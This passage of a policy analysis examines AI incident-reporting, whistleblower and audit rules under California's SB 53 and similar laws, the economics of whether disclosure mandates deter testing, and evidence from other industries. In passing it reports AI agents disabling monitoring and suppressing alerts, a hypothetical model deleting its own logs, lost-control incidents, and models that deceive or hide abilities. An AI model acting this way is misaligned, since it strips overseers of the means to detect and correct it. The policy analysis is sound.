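If a company keeps a finding to itself, an employee is the person most likely to reveal it. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act protects disclosures to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to colleagues who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem, but not disclosures to journalists.

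A safety researcher who studied the log-deleting model would probably qualify for whistleblower protection. The engineers who first noticed the missing entries might not, because assessing such risks isn't their job. Contractors lost their protection in the bill's final amendments. Winshell (2025) criticized those changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an article for the San Francisco Public Press. He counts thousands of low- and mid-level staff among the people left out, along with freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members.

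An older California law already protects employees in any job who report suspected violations of the law to certain recipients, as the Assembly committee notes in its analysis, so "illusion" goes a little too far. An engineer who reasonably believed that the company had illegally withheld an incident report could rely on that law. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but only for safety staff. Misalignment findings will often fall into this category because the definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that an engineer may see something alarming that the company has no duty to report.

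Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give the person who raised one a monthly update. An employee who wins a case under these provisions can recover legal fees, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). From January 2027, the attorney general must give the governor and legislature an annual summary of the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed. These summaries should give the first indication of whether employees use the protections.

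The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections of its own. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors and board members as well as employees.

### Auditors with no one to audit

An auditor with access to internal records could find a problem that no employee reports and no official suspects. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to hire one. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its annual audits begin in 2028, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company followed its own published framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe.

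In the example, an auditor might find that the company had promised to assess attempts to evade monitoring but never did. If the framework had said only that the company "may" assess them, the company would have passed. The NYU Stern centre likewise criticises commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input" because nobody can meaningfully audit them. A breach found in Illinois could also create legal problems in California, where failing to follow the framework is a violation too.

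Trade groups including NetChoice argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway. The NYU Stern centre replied to the trade groups that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop auditing, and that auditors can check a company against its own promises without agreeing on what makes a model safe. The second point is the better one, but such an audit can only show whether a company kept its promises.

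California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have started in 2030. They have since passed AB 1405, which regulates auditors but does not require companies to hire them. Newsom signed it and another law on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq. From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to audit compliance with state AI law. They may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that could impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Keeping these records would address part of LaRoche's concern about lost evidence, but only for companies that choose an audit.

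SB 813 creates an optional higher tier of checks by independent verification organizations. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The exact effect is uncertain, but a company might reasonably choose an audit for the legal protection it could offer.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, a level none of its earlier models had reached. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI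 disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card it published with the model.

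The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure about the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes, and an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. The group also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear rule before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous.

The dispute depends on one passage in an OpenAI document. If courts accept any plausible reading a company offers of its own document, companies will have good reason to write vaguely. A stricter court could hold OpenAI to what a careful reader would have understood before the release and give little weight to a clarification released with the model. The penalty section doesn't settle which approach is right. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, SB 53 imposed a duty to act, by requiring safeguards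 against misalignment before release, but only because OpenAI had promised them.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no known public action followed. The Midas Project made its accusation using only OpenAI's published documents, which it couldn't have done for an incident that OpenAI had kept private.

### California's lawsuit and other inquiries

The only major case California has brought over misaligned models relies on older law. The state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance on 16 November 2026 and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, 400 times as much.

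The total penalty would depend on what a court counted as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted one violation per incident for each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted the people OpenAI allegedly misled.

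The older laws give the state two advantages over SB 53. Neither claim depends on SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds, and the state can seek more than fines, the only remedy in SB 53's penalty section. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its business practices. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

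The state says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the 80 incidents (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). If that is right, California's attorney general still lacked the details ten months after SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, took effect. Cal OES may have received some of those details in confidence, but most of the 80 incidents probably didn't meet SB 53's definition of a loss-of-control incident, which requires death or injury.

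One episode in the complaint looks more like a reportable incident than the Hugging Face break-in does. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for staged tests would not apply, and the main remaining question would be whether they had materially increased catastrophic risk.

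OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Alabama's attorney general is also investigating and issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission is examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

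The European Commission has so far only asked companies questions. Punto Informatico reported that the Commission had opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to ECO, in November it asked both companies more questions about incidents. The Commission's powers allow it to do much more, but they are still new.

By early December 2026, no authority was publicly known to have imposed a penalty or issued an order under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Neither was yet possible under the RAISE Act. The absence of penalties is weak evidence that companies have complied, since investigations often take longer than these laws have applied and many breaches would be hard to detect.

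### Proposals to report more and check the reports

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 giving state agencies and outside experts two months to advise on how to strengthen California's law. According to Random Lengths News, he wanted the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack. He also wanted independent verifiers to work inside frontier companies and check their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

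A wider definition would close the most obvious gap in SB 53, but somebody would have to pick out the dangerous incidents from many more reports. OpenAI alone could have sent Cal OES more than 80 if every loss of control during testing had counted. The model that deleted logs might still have gone unreported, because it never left the company's systems and its developer could deny having lost control of it. On-site verifiers would have a better chance of finding that case, provided they could see the logs and were free to report what they found.

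The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, published on 10 November, also calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation and for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents. It warns that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. Some contributors now have a professional interest in the outcome. One has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

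OpenAI's August request for changes to SB 53 is harder to classify. Requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation, which SB 53 mostly leaves up to them, would not by itself make them report more, but companies that monitor are more likely to find something to report. OpenAI limited the proposal to threats to third parties, so it would not cover a model that deceived only its developer.

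### Proposals that would require action

In the same request, OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, specifically to prevent models from "circumventing internal security controls", Engadget reports. This duty would go beyond reporting, because a company would have to improve a weak control, not just describe it accurately.

The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go furthest. Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman advised on them. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, Random Lengths News reports. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without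 human input. The recommendations would also expand incident reporting, but the other measures would limit what a company could do after reporting an incident.

For the log-deleting model, the baseline standards would probably matter most. If California required monitoring that a model could not alter, the company would have to fix its logs before continuing, whatever it had promised in its framework. The shutdown power is meant for emergencies, and a model that tampers with logs but does no damage might never meet the test for using it.

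A leading objection is that regulation might curtail innovation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly for that reason, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). President Trump opposes a slowdown and favours faster development because of competition with China. In practice, an official might also order a shutdown on thin evidence and cut off customers who depend on the model. A standard that suits current models could be useless for the next ones.

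Voluntary safeguards failed at more than one company in the incidents of 2026, which has strengthened the other side of the argument. But the recommendations aren't binding unless California's legislature turns them into law, and in September Newsom had only raised the possibility of a special session.

### One federal rule or several state ones

The federal government could make much of this debate irrelevant by overriding state law. In 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The Federal Communications Commission also suggested it might use its own authority to override state rules. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State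 AI Preemption*, 2025). The accord AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no enforceable duty to replace those in state law.

There is a good case for a national law because developers will soon have to follow different reporting deadlines and audit rules in different states. One federal office could receive all the reports and hire specialists that states would otherwise compete for. OpenAI has suggested that the state laws could become a blueprint for a national standard.

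Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that Congress should legislate but thinks SB 53 would be a poor model. The group objects that the law has no systematic verification, no minimum standard for a company's promises, no emergency power and no general duty to reduce a known risk. It wants a federal agency that can set standards and change which companies and incidents the law covers. A company might fairly complain that it could not know in advance what such an agency would require.

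The choice matters more because Congress can take many years to revise a statute, even when most members want to, while California can amend its law within a year, as it may do in 2027. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, Illinois could lose its audits before the first one began.

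## What economic theory predicts about a duty to report

Economic theory suggests that a duty to report faults can discourage companies from looking for them, since companies can often choose whether to look. Most proposals to widen the reporting rules instead assume that companies will keep finding the same problems and report more of them. Economists developed their argument for products such as drugs and houses, so its relevance here depends on whether their assumptions hold for AI developers.

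### Why sellers might disclose voluntarily

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained why a seller might reveal even bad news without a mandate. For example, a man might sell boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know he has counted the apples. He may keep quiet or make a vague claim, but he can't lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. He therefore gains nothing by hiding the number.

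In what economists call unravelling, the sellers with the best products disclose their quality first, which makes silence look worse for everyone else. Grossman showed that the result holds even for a monopolist who sells to each customer only once, and who therefore has the most to gain from misleading them.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. The model also covers a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

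If these conditions held for AI, California might have needed little more than its ban on misleading statements. Customers and officials would know which tests a developer had run, and if its system card left out a result, they would assume the result was bad.

Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has run a test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, buyers can't tell whether a silent company got a bad test result or never tested its product. They think somewhat less of the product but don't assume the worst, so a company with a bad result can pass for one that never tested. A company that really never tested can't easily prove it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors can't certify this, though a government with subpoena power can sometimes find out. Similarly, a system card that doesn't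 mention log tampering could come from a developer that never looked for it or from one that found many cases.

Claims about alignment are also hard to check. Grossman's result applies only to claims that anyone can easily verify after the sale, so it does not cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model is well aligned is much more like the doctor's claim than like a seller's count of apples, which a buyer can check.

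Heavier penalties for silence may not make developers report more. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if he hides his estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of being caught rises. A likely reason is that buyers will pay more for a silent seller's asset if they expect compensation for any deception. This result doesn't apply directly to SB 53, because customers can't sue under its penalty section, but it is a reason to doubt that larger fines always increase disclosure.

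### How a duty to report can discourage testing

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) described a paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Testing is free in their model. Without a mandate, a seller may as well test, because it can hide a bad result. Buyers know this and treat silence as bad news, which leads the seller to disclose what it finds, a process called unravelling. With a mandate, buyers can assume that a silent, law-abiding seller hasn't tested, so the seller can stay ignorant without giving them reason to suspect the worst.

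Less testing can be socially desirable. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that can raise the value of what someone is selling from information that only reveals its value early. In his model, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) describe it in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, the buyer and seller start out equally informed, and the seller has all the bargaining power. Sellers who may stay silent test too much, because they spend money looking for favorable results and withhold unfavorable ones. If they must disclose the results, they test only when the information is worth its cost. Shavell concluded that requiring sellers to disclose was socially desirable.

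In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, each company sells a different product of unknown risk, has its own cost of testing and isn't liable for harm. A mandate again reduces testing, but it can leave society better or worse off.

An example with invented numbers, based on the paper's case of straight-line demand, shows why. A product is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. The company earns 25 if buyers know it is harmless, 9 if they know it is harmful and 16 if they expect the average. Under a mandate, a company earns 17 on average if it tests and 16 if it doesn't, so the test is worth 1. If the company can hide a bad result, testing raises its earnings only when the result is good, which happens half the time. It then earns 25, while a silent company earns at most 16, so the test is worth at least 4.5 on average.

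In this case, the test is worth 2 to society under Polinsky and Shavell's formula. If the test costs 3, a company that can stay silent will run it even though it costs more than it is worth to society. If it costs 1.2, a company under a mandate will skip it even though it is worth running.

Polinsky and Shavell also considered liability. If companies pay only for harm caused by negligence, the results stay the same, because the companies take enough care to avoid paying. If they pay for all harm, customers expect full compensation and don't care about the risk, so a disclosure mandate changes nothing. Neither version fits AI well, because a misaligned model can harm people who never bought it, as Hugging Face found. Reporting a fault may hurt a developer less through worried customers than through officials, courts and the press.

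The model also leaves out the decision that matters most for misalignment, which is whether to fix a product after testing it. Bar-Gill and Porat allow for repairs. They imagine a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house and could hire a surveyor to check before she sells. Unlike Shavell's seller, she knows more than the buyer before anyone investigates. Under a disclosure mandate, owners who expect bad news avoid the survey so that buyers can't distinguish their houses from sounder ones, and the houses that most need a survey don't get one.

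In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, mandatory disclosure is better than voluntary disclosure because only the buyer can make repairs, and a buyer who doesn't know about a defect won't repair it. Voluntary disclosure can be better if the seller can also make repairs before the sale, because she may investigate more and fix what she finds. Before a launch, an AI developer is in much the same position as a seller who can make repairs.

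### A developer decides whether to test

Suppose a developer is considering an optional test for log tampering before a launch. The test costs 1 and produces information worth 1.5 to the developer for other purposes, such as improving the product. The chance of a fault is 0.2. Fixing the fault would cost 10, including delay, and releasing the model with the fault would cost the developer 6 in expectation.

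Without a reporting duty, a developer that skips the test has an expected payoff of −0.2 × 6 = −1.2. Testing costs 1 and brings a gain of 1.5. If the test finds a fault, the developer knowingly releases it, because releasing it costs 6 and fixing it costs 10. The expected payoff from testing is therefore 1.5 − 1 − 1.2 = −0.7, which is higher than −1.2, so the developer tests the model.

If a reporting duty adds 8 to the cost of releasing a known fault, through bad publicity and questions from officials, that cost rises to 14. Fixing a fault costs 10, so the developer would fix any it found. But testing now has a payoff of 1.5 − 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.5, which is worse than the −1.2 from not testing, so the developer skips the test. The model is as likely to launch with the fault as before, but the developer no longer knows whether it is there.

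| Rule | Don't test | Test and release any fault | Test and fix any fault | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting duty | −1.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 | Test and release |
| Duty to report | −1.2 | −2.3 | −1.5 | Don't test |
| Duty to report, plus a penalty of 0.5 for not testing | −1.7 | −2.3 | −1.5 | Test and fix |

Any expected penalty above 0.3 for skipping the test would restore testing and lead to a fix. If the state catches only one in ten developers who skip the test, the fine has to be more than 3.

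In this example, changing the cost of reporting can't by itself lead the developer to fix the fault. If reporting adds less than 2.5 to the cost of releasing a known fault, the developer tests, reports the fault and releases the model anyway. If it adds more than 2.5, the developer stops testing. Fixing a known fault is cheaper than releasing it only if reporting adds more than 4, and at that level the developer doesn't test, so it doesn't find the fault.

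Fairly small changes to the other numbers reverse this result. With the original reporting cost of 8, the developer would test and fix the fault even without a penalty if the test's other benefits were worth more than 1.8, if the fix cost less than 8.5, or if it thought the chance of a fault was below 12.5%. The duty therefore works only on developers that have little reason to expect a fault, much as Bar-Gill and Porat found with houses.

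### How the three rules change the calculation

SB 53 and the RAISE Act resemble the table's middle row because neither sets minimum tests. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements to remove the incentive to skip assessments. They also note METR's argument that periodic reporting gives companies less reason to rush an assessment before a launch. The quarterly internal-use summaries have that advantage.

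But the state laws may add much less than 8 to the cost of a known fault. A short summary without failure rates is unlikely to embarrass a company much, and the result of a staged deception test never becomes an incident report. If the added cost is below 2.5, the developer keeps testing, but it reports the fault and releases the model without fixing it. Weak reporting terms would then preserve testing while putting little pressure on developers to fix what they find.

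The EU Code is closer to the bottom row, because signatories must evaluate their models. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would not harm testing if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. They cite American rules that require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and to test how well a mattress resists fire but not how toxic its smoke is. Similarly, a signatory could run good deception tests without creating the situation in which its model deletes logs.

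A developer could also choose a test that reveals little. *Test Design*, a theoretical study, finds that simple pass/fail tests tend to dominate when sellers choose what information to produce, and that a higher standard for passing could help. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods, which gives the AI Office some basis for rejecting a weak test.

Confidentiality should reduce the disincentive to investigate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside assessors if the findings stay private. But the public then can't judge whether the developer dealt with the problems. Bar-Gill and Porat studied a compromise for house sales, in which the seller must disclose what she knows, but only after the contract is concluded. Sellers then investigate more than if they had to disclose before the sale, but less than if they never had to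 disclose. The confidential Model Report might have a similar effect, because customers don't see it when they buy. The AI Office does see it, however, so a bad result still hurts the developer.

Governments could also reward companies for finding faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safe harbours that reduce penalties for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. In the example, the developer would test again, even without any penalty, if finding, reporting and fixing a fault brought it a benefit worth more than 1.5. Bommasani and colleagues suggested a related incentive, which would let manufacturers satisfy some reporting requirements through pre-market testing that others can verify.

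### Why developers might test anyway

Developers have many reasons to test that are unrelated to reporting. A model that tampers with logs, for example, is a worse product and a danger to its developer's own systems. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a mandate reduces testing but doesn't end it, because information about risk still has some value to the company. In the example, an extra 0.3 of value is enough for the developer to still run the test. This argument is convincing for tests a developer needs to build a usable model, but less convincing for an open-ended search for rare deception, which may produce little besides bad news.

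Companies also have reasons unrelated to SB 53 to avoid findings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how companies and insurers conceal the results of investigations because they could become evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and expects the same in AI. A developer that avoids a deception test might therefore be worried about lawsuits rather than reporting rules. The paper argues that disclosure mandates would help, because the rest of an industry learns little from good investigations if companies keep the results to themselves.

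Another reply is that a company can't easily hide a decision to skip a test. Its staff know which tests it ran, and rivals can compare its system card with their own. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarizes Gentzkow and Kamenica's result that disclosure requirements don't change outcomes if everyone can observe how a seller gathers evidence and the seller can prove what it found. It also describes work by Henry in which a seller whose research is hidden may do more of it, to counter the suspicion that it publishes selectively.

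This reply works best for familiar tests. If a developer's last system card included a deception test and the new one doesn't, customers and journalists can ask why. Bar-Gill and Porat observe that a seller's right to stay silent is worth little if she must answer truthfully when a buyer asks whether she investigated and got bad news. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could make a false denial risky, but not a refusal to answer. Outsiders are much less likely to notice that a developer left out a new kind of test that no rival has published. Employees might notice, but their knowledge restores unravelling only if somebody tells the public.

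A published framework can also commit a developer to testing. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework enforceable, so a large developer that promises to test for log tampering can be penalized for skipping the test. But a developer that expects a bad result can leave the test out of its next framework, so the commitment is most useful when the developer makes it before having reason to fear the result.

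### What would support or undermine the prediction

A fall in published findings could mean safer models or less testing, so counting findings won't show whether reporting rules discourage testing. The total number of tests isn't much better evidence, because developers may test more each year as their models become more dangerous, even if the rules make the increase smaller than it would otherwise be.

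A more telling sign would be a developer dropping a misalignment test without a technical reason soon after one of its models did badly on it. Other signs would be developers moving such tests out of their catastrophic-risk assessments, or reporting only a pass instead of a failure rate. Tests of safeguards deserve particular attention because *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that developers may be reluctant to disclose results that point to weak safeguards. Internal records would be even better evidence, especially if they showed lawyers advising against a test because the company would have to report the result.

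xAI's removal of its honesty threshold from its framework fits the prediction, but xAI may still run the test. OpenAI's new alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra count modestly against it, as does the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI added both while SB 53 applied, though the break-in had also given it an unusually strong reason to test.

Developers that had not recently suffered a public failure could provide stronger evidence against the prediction. If they kept adding optional deception tests and publishing bad results, even for models they had reason to worry about, the disincentive would probably be small. It would support the prediction if they cut back on those tests but kept running the ones the Code requires.

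## What reporting duties did in other industries

Researchers have measured what happened when governments made mines, restaurants and hospitals disclose their safety records. In the best of these studies, a rule covered some organizations but not other similar ones, so the researchers could compare how the two groups changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for anything that affects both groups equally, such as better technology. It can mislead if something else affects one group more at about the same time as the rule, which seems to have happened in the best-known study.

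### Mines that had to repeat public records

After 29 miners died at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, now had to list serious violations, proposed penalties and deaths at their mines in their financial reports. They also had to file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger. The federal mine inspectorate had posted the same records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection, so the rule only put already public information where investors would see it.

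In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) studied whether requiring companies to disclose mine safety records in their financial reports made mines safer. Their 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compares 2,726 mines belonging to 151 registered companies with 23,533 other mines between 2002 and 2013. After the rule took effect, citations for safety violations fell by about 11% at the registered companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

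Injuries fell along with citations, which suggests that the mines became safer and not just that inspectors became more lenient once a serious citation had consequences for a company's investors. If inspectors had been downgrading serious violations, the less serious citations that companies don't have to disclose should have increased, but Christensen and colleagues found no sign of that.

A bigger weakness is that Congress acted because of the Upper Big Branch disaster, and public anger might have pushed large registered companies to improve even without the rule. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at a 2006 law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and found that registered and unregistered companies responded to it in the same way. This makes the effect of the disclosure rule more believable, though Upper Big Branch could still have affected the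 two groups differently.

Investors seem to be part of the explanation. When a company filed a notice of imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds, especially those that promise socially responsible investment, cut their holdings. Executives also had to sign off on the safety record every quarter, which may have made them pay attention to it.

Congress set no materiality threshold, so companies had to report every serious violation even if it made no difference to their finances. SB 53 takes nearly the opposite approach to deception by a model, which developers must report only if it involves a materially increased catastrophic risk.

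### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter-grade card after each hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card in the window, while others left the choice to the restaurant for at least the first few months.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that inspection scores rose by 5.3% where restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards. They also reported that revenue at A-grade restaurants rose by 5.7%, although revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards existed. In the same study, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California and to admissions for other digestive disorders.

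The result for inspection scores is hard to interpret because every inspected restaurant in the county received a card, which left no control group. The number of restaurants scoring exactly 90 also jumped. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. The hospital data were therefore their main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, because lenient scoring would not reduce hospital admissions.

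Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the hospital finding did not hold up. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. The data showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before grading began, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

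Ho and colleagues also reran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. The region had not done so, but the estimated effect was still about as large as the one for Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They found that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen clearly relative to central and northern California, but not relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, but salmonella rates were already falling before 1998, so the end of the outbreak better explains most of the regional decline.

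The grades may still have affected health. Jin and Leslie could classify only 309 to 431 hospital admissions a year in Los Angeles County as food-related, and a few outbreaks can account for much of that total. Ho and colleagues noted in their working paper that sounder research designs could not reliably detect even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so it still seems likely that diners used the grades and restaurants tried to earn better ones, but nobody knows whether fewer people fell ill.

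In a later San Francisco experiment, *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 study. In 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified, officials or commentators cited the study's illness finding. Frontier AI laws have spread with even less evidence, since New York and Illinois adopted much of SB 53 within months after it took effect.

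### Heart surgeons and healthier patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published similar report cards from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a surgeon who took difficult cases would not look incompetent. But a surgeon examining a patient could see risks that were not in the state's data, and could improve a score by turning away patients who had them.

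Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*, using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the year before treatment. By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, showed no such shift.

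Sicker heart attack patients did worse under the report cards. The share who returned to the hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 9%, and hospital spending on them also increased. Dranove and colleagues found a small health benefit for healthier patients, who had more bypass surgery, but concluded that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run.

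Earlier research, which looked only at patients who received surgery, had credited New York's report cards with saving lives. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at those patients, they also found lower mortality, by about one percentage point, but the death rate fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people. The harm appeared only when researchers also included patients who might have had surgery but didn't.

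Judging AI developers by their published findings has the same problem. A developer's results will look better if it leaves its most worrying tests out of its catastrophic-risk assessment, or if nobody counts the models it shelved. A fair comparison would need a list of every model each developer trained and every misalignment test it ran.

Dranove and colleagues warned that their results were not a case against all report cards. They had at most four years of data, and the report cards might have encouraged hospitals to improve over a longer period. Sicker patients did become more likely to reach teaching hospitals, which suggests that some people used the information well. Dranove and colleagues also suggested reporting on everyone with a given illness, such as a heart attack, because hospitals have less control over who has the illness than over who gets surgery.

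### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied a policy that publicized violations only after inspectors had found them. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff usually got a press release and those fined just below it did not, although their violations were similar. Johnson could therefore compare what happened around the two groups.

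The main effect was on other employers. Nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations after a press release, and Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Employers seemed to fear how their workers would react. The study measures the effect of publicity only for fines near the cutoff, so it can't show what would happen if OSHA publicized every minor violation.

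California has no equivalent, because the summaries of incident reports that Cal OES will publish won't name any developer. Frontier developers compete for a small group of researchers, who might well react to news of an incident at an employer. Voluntary disclosures and leaks already put some of that pressure on developers, but without a regulator's confirmation of what happened.

### Clinical trials that named their outcomes in advance

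A drug trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and if researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the data, they can make an ineffective drug look useful. Registration limits this by having them publicly declare the main outcome in advance. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American database for these declarations, opened in 2000.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government funder. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%).

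That is a large fall, but the study only compares earlier trials with later ones and has no control group unaffected by registration. Standard heart treatment also improved over those decades, so new drugs may have had less room to help. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but the study doesn't show how much.

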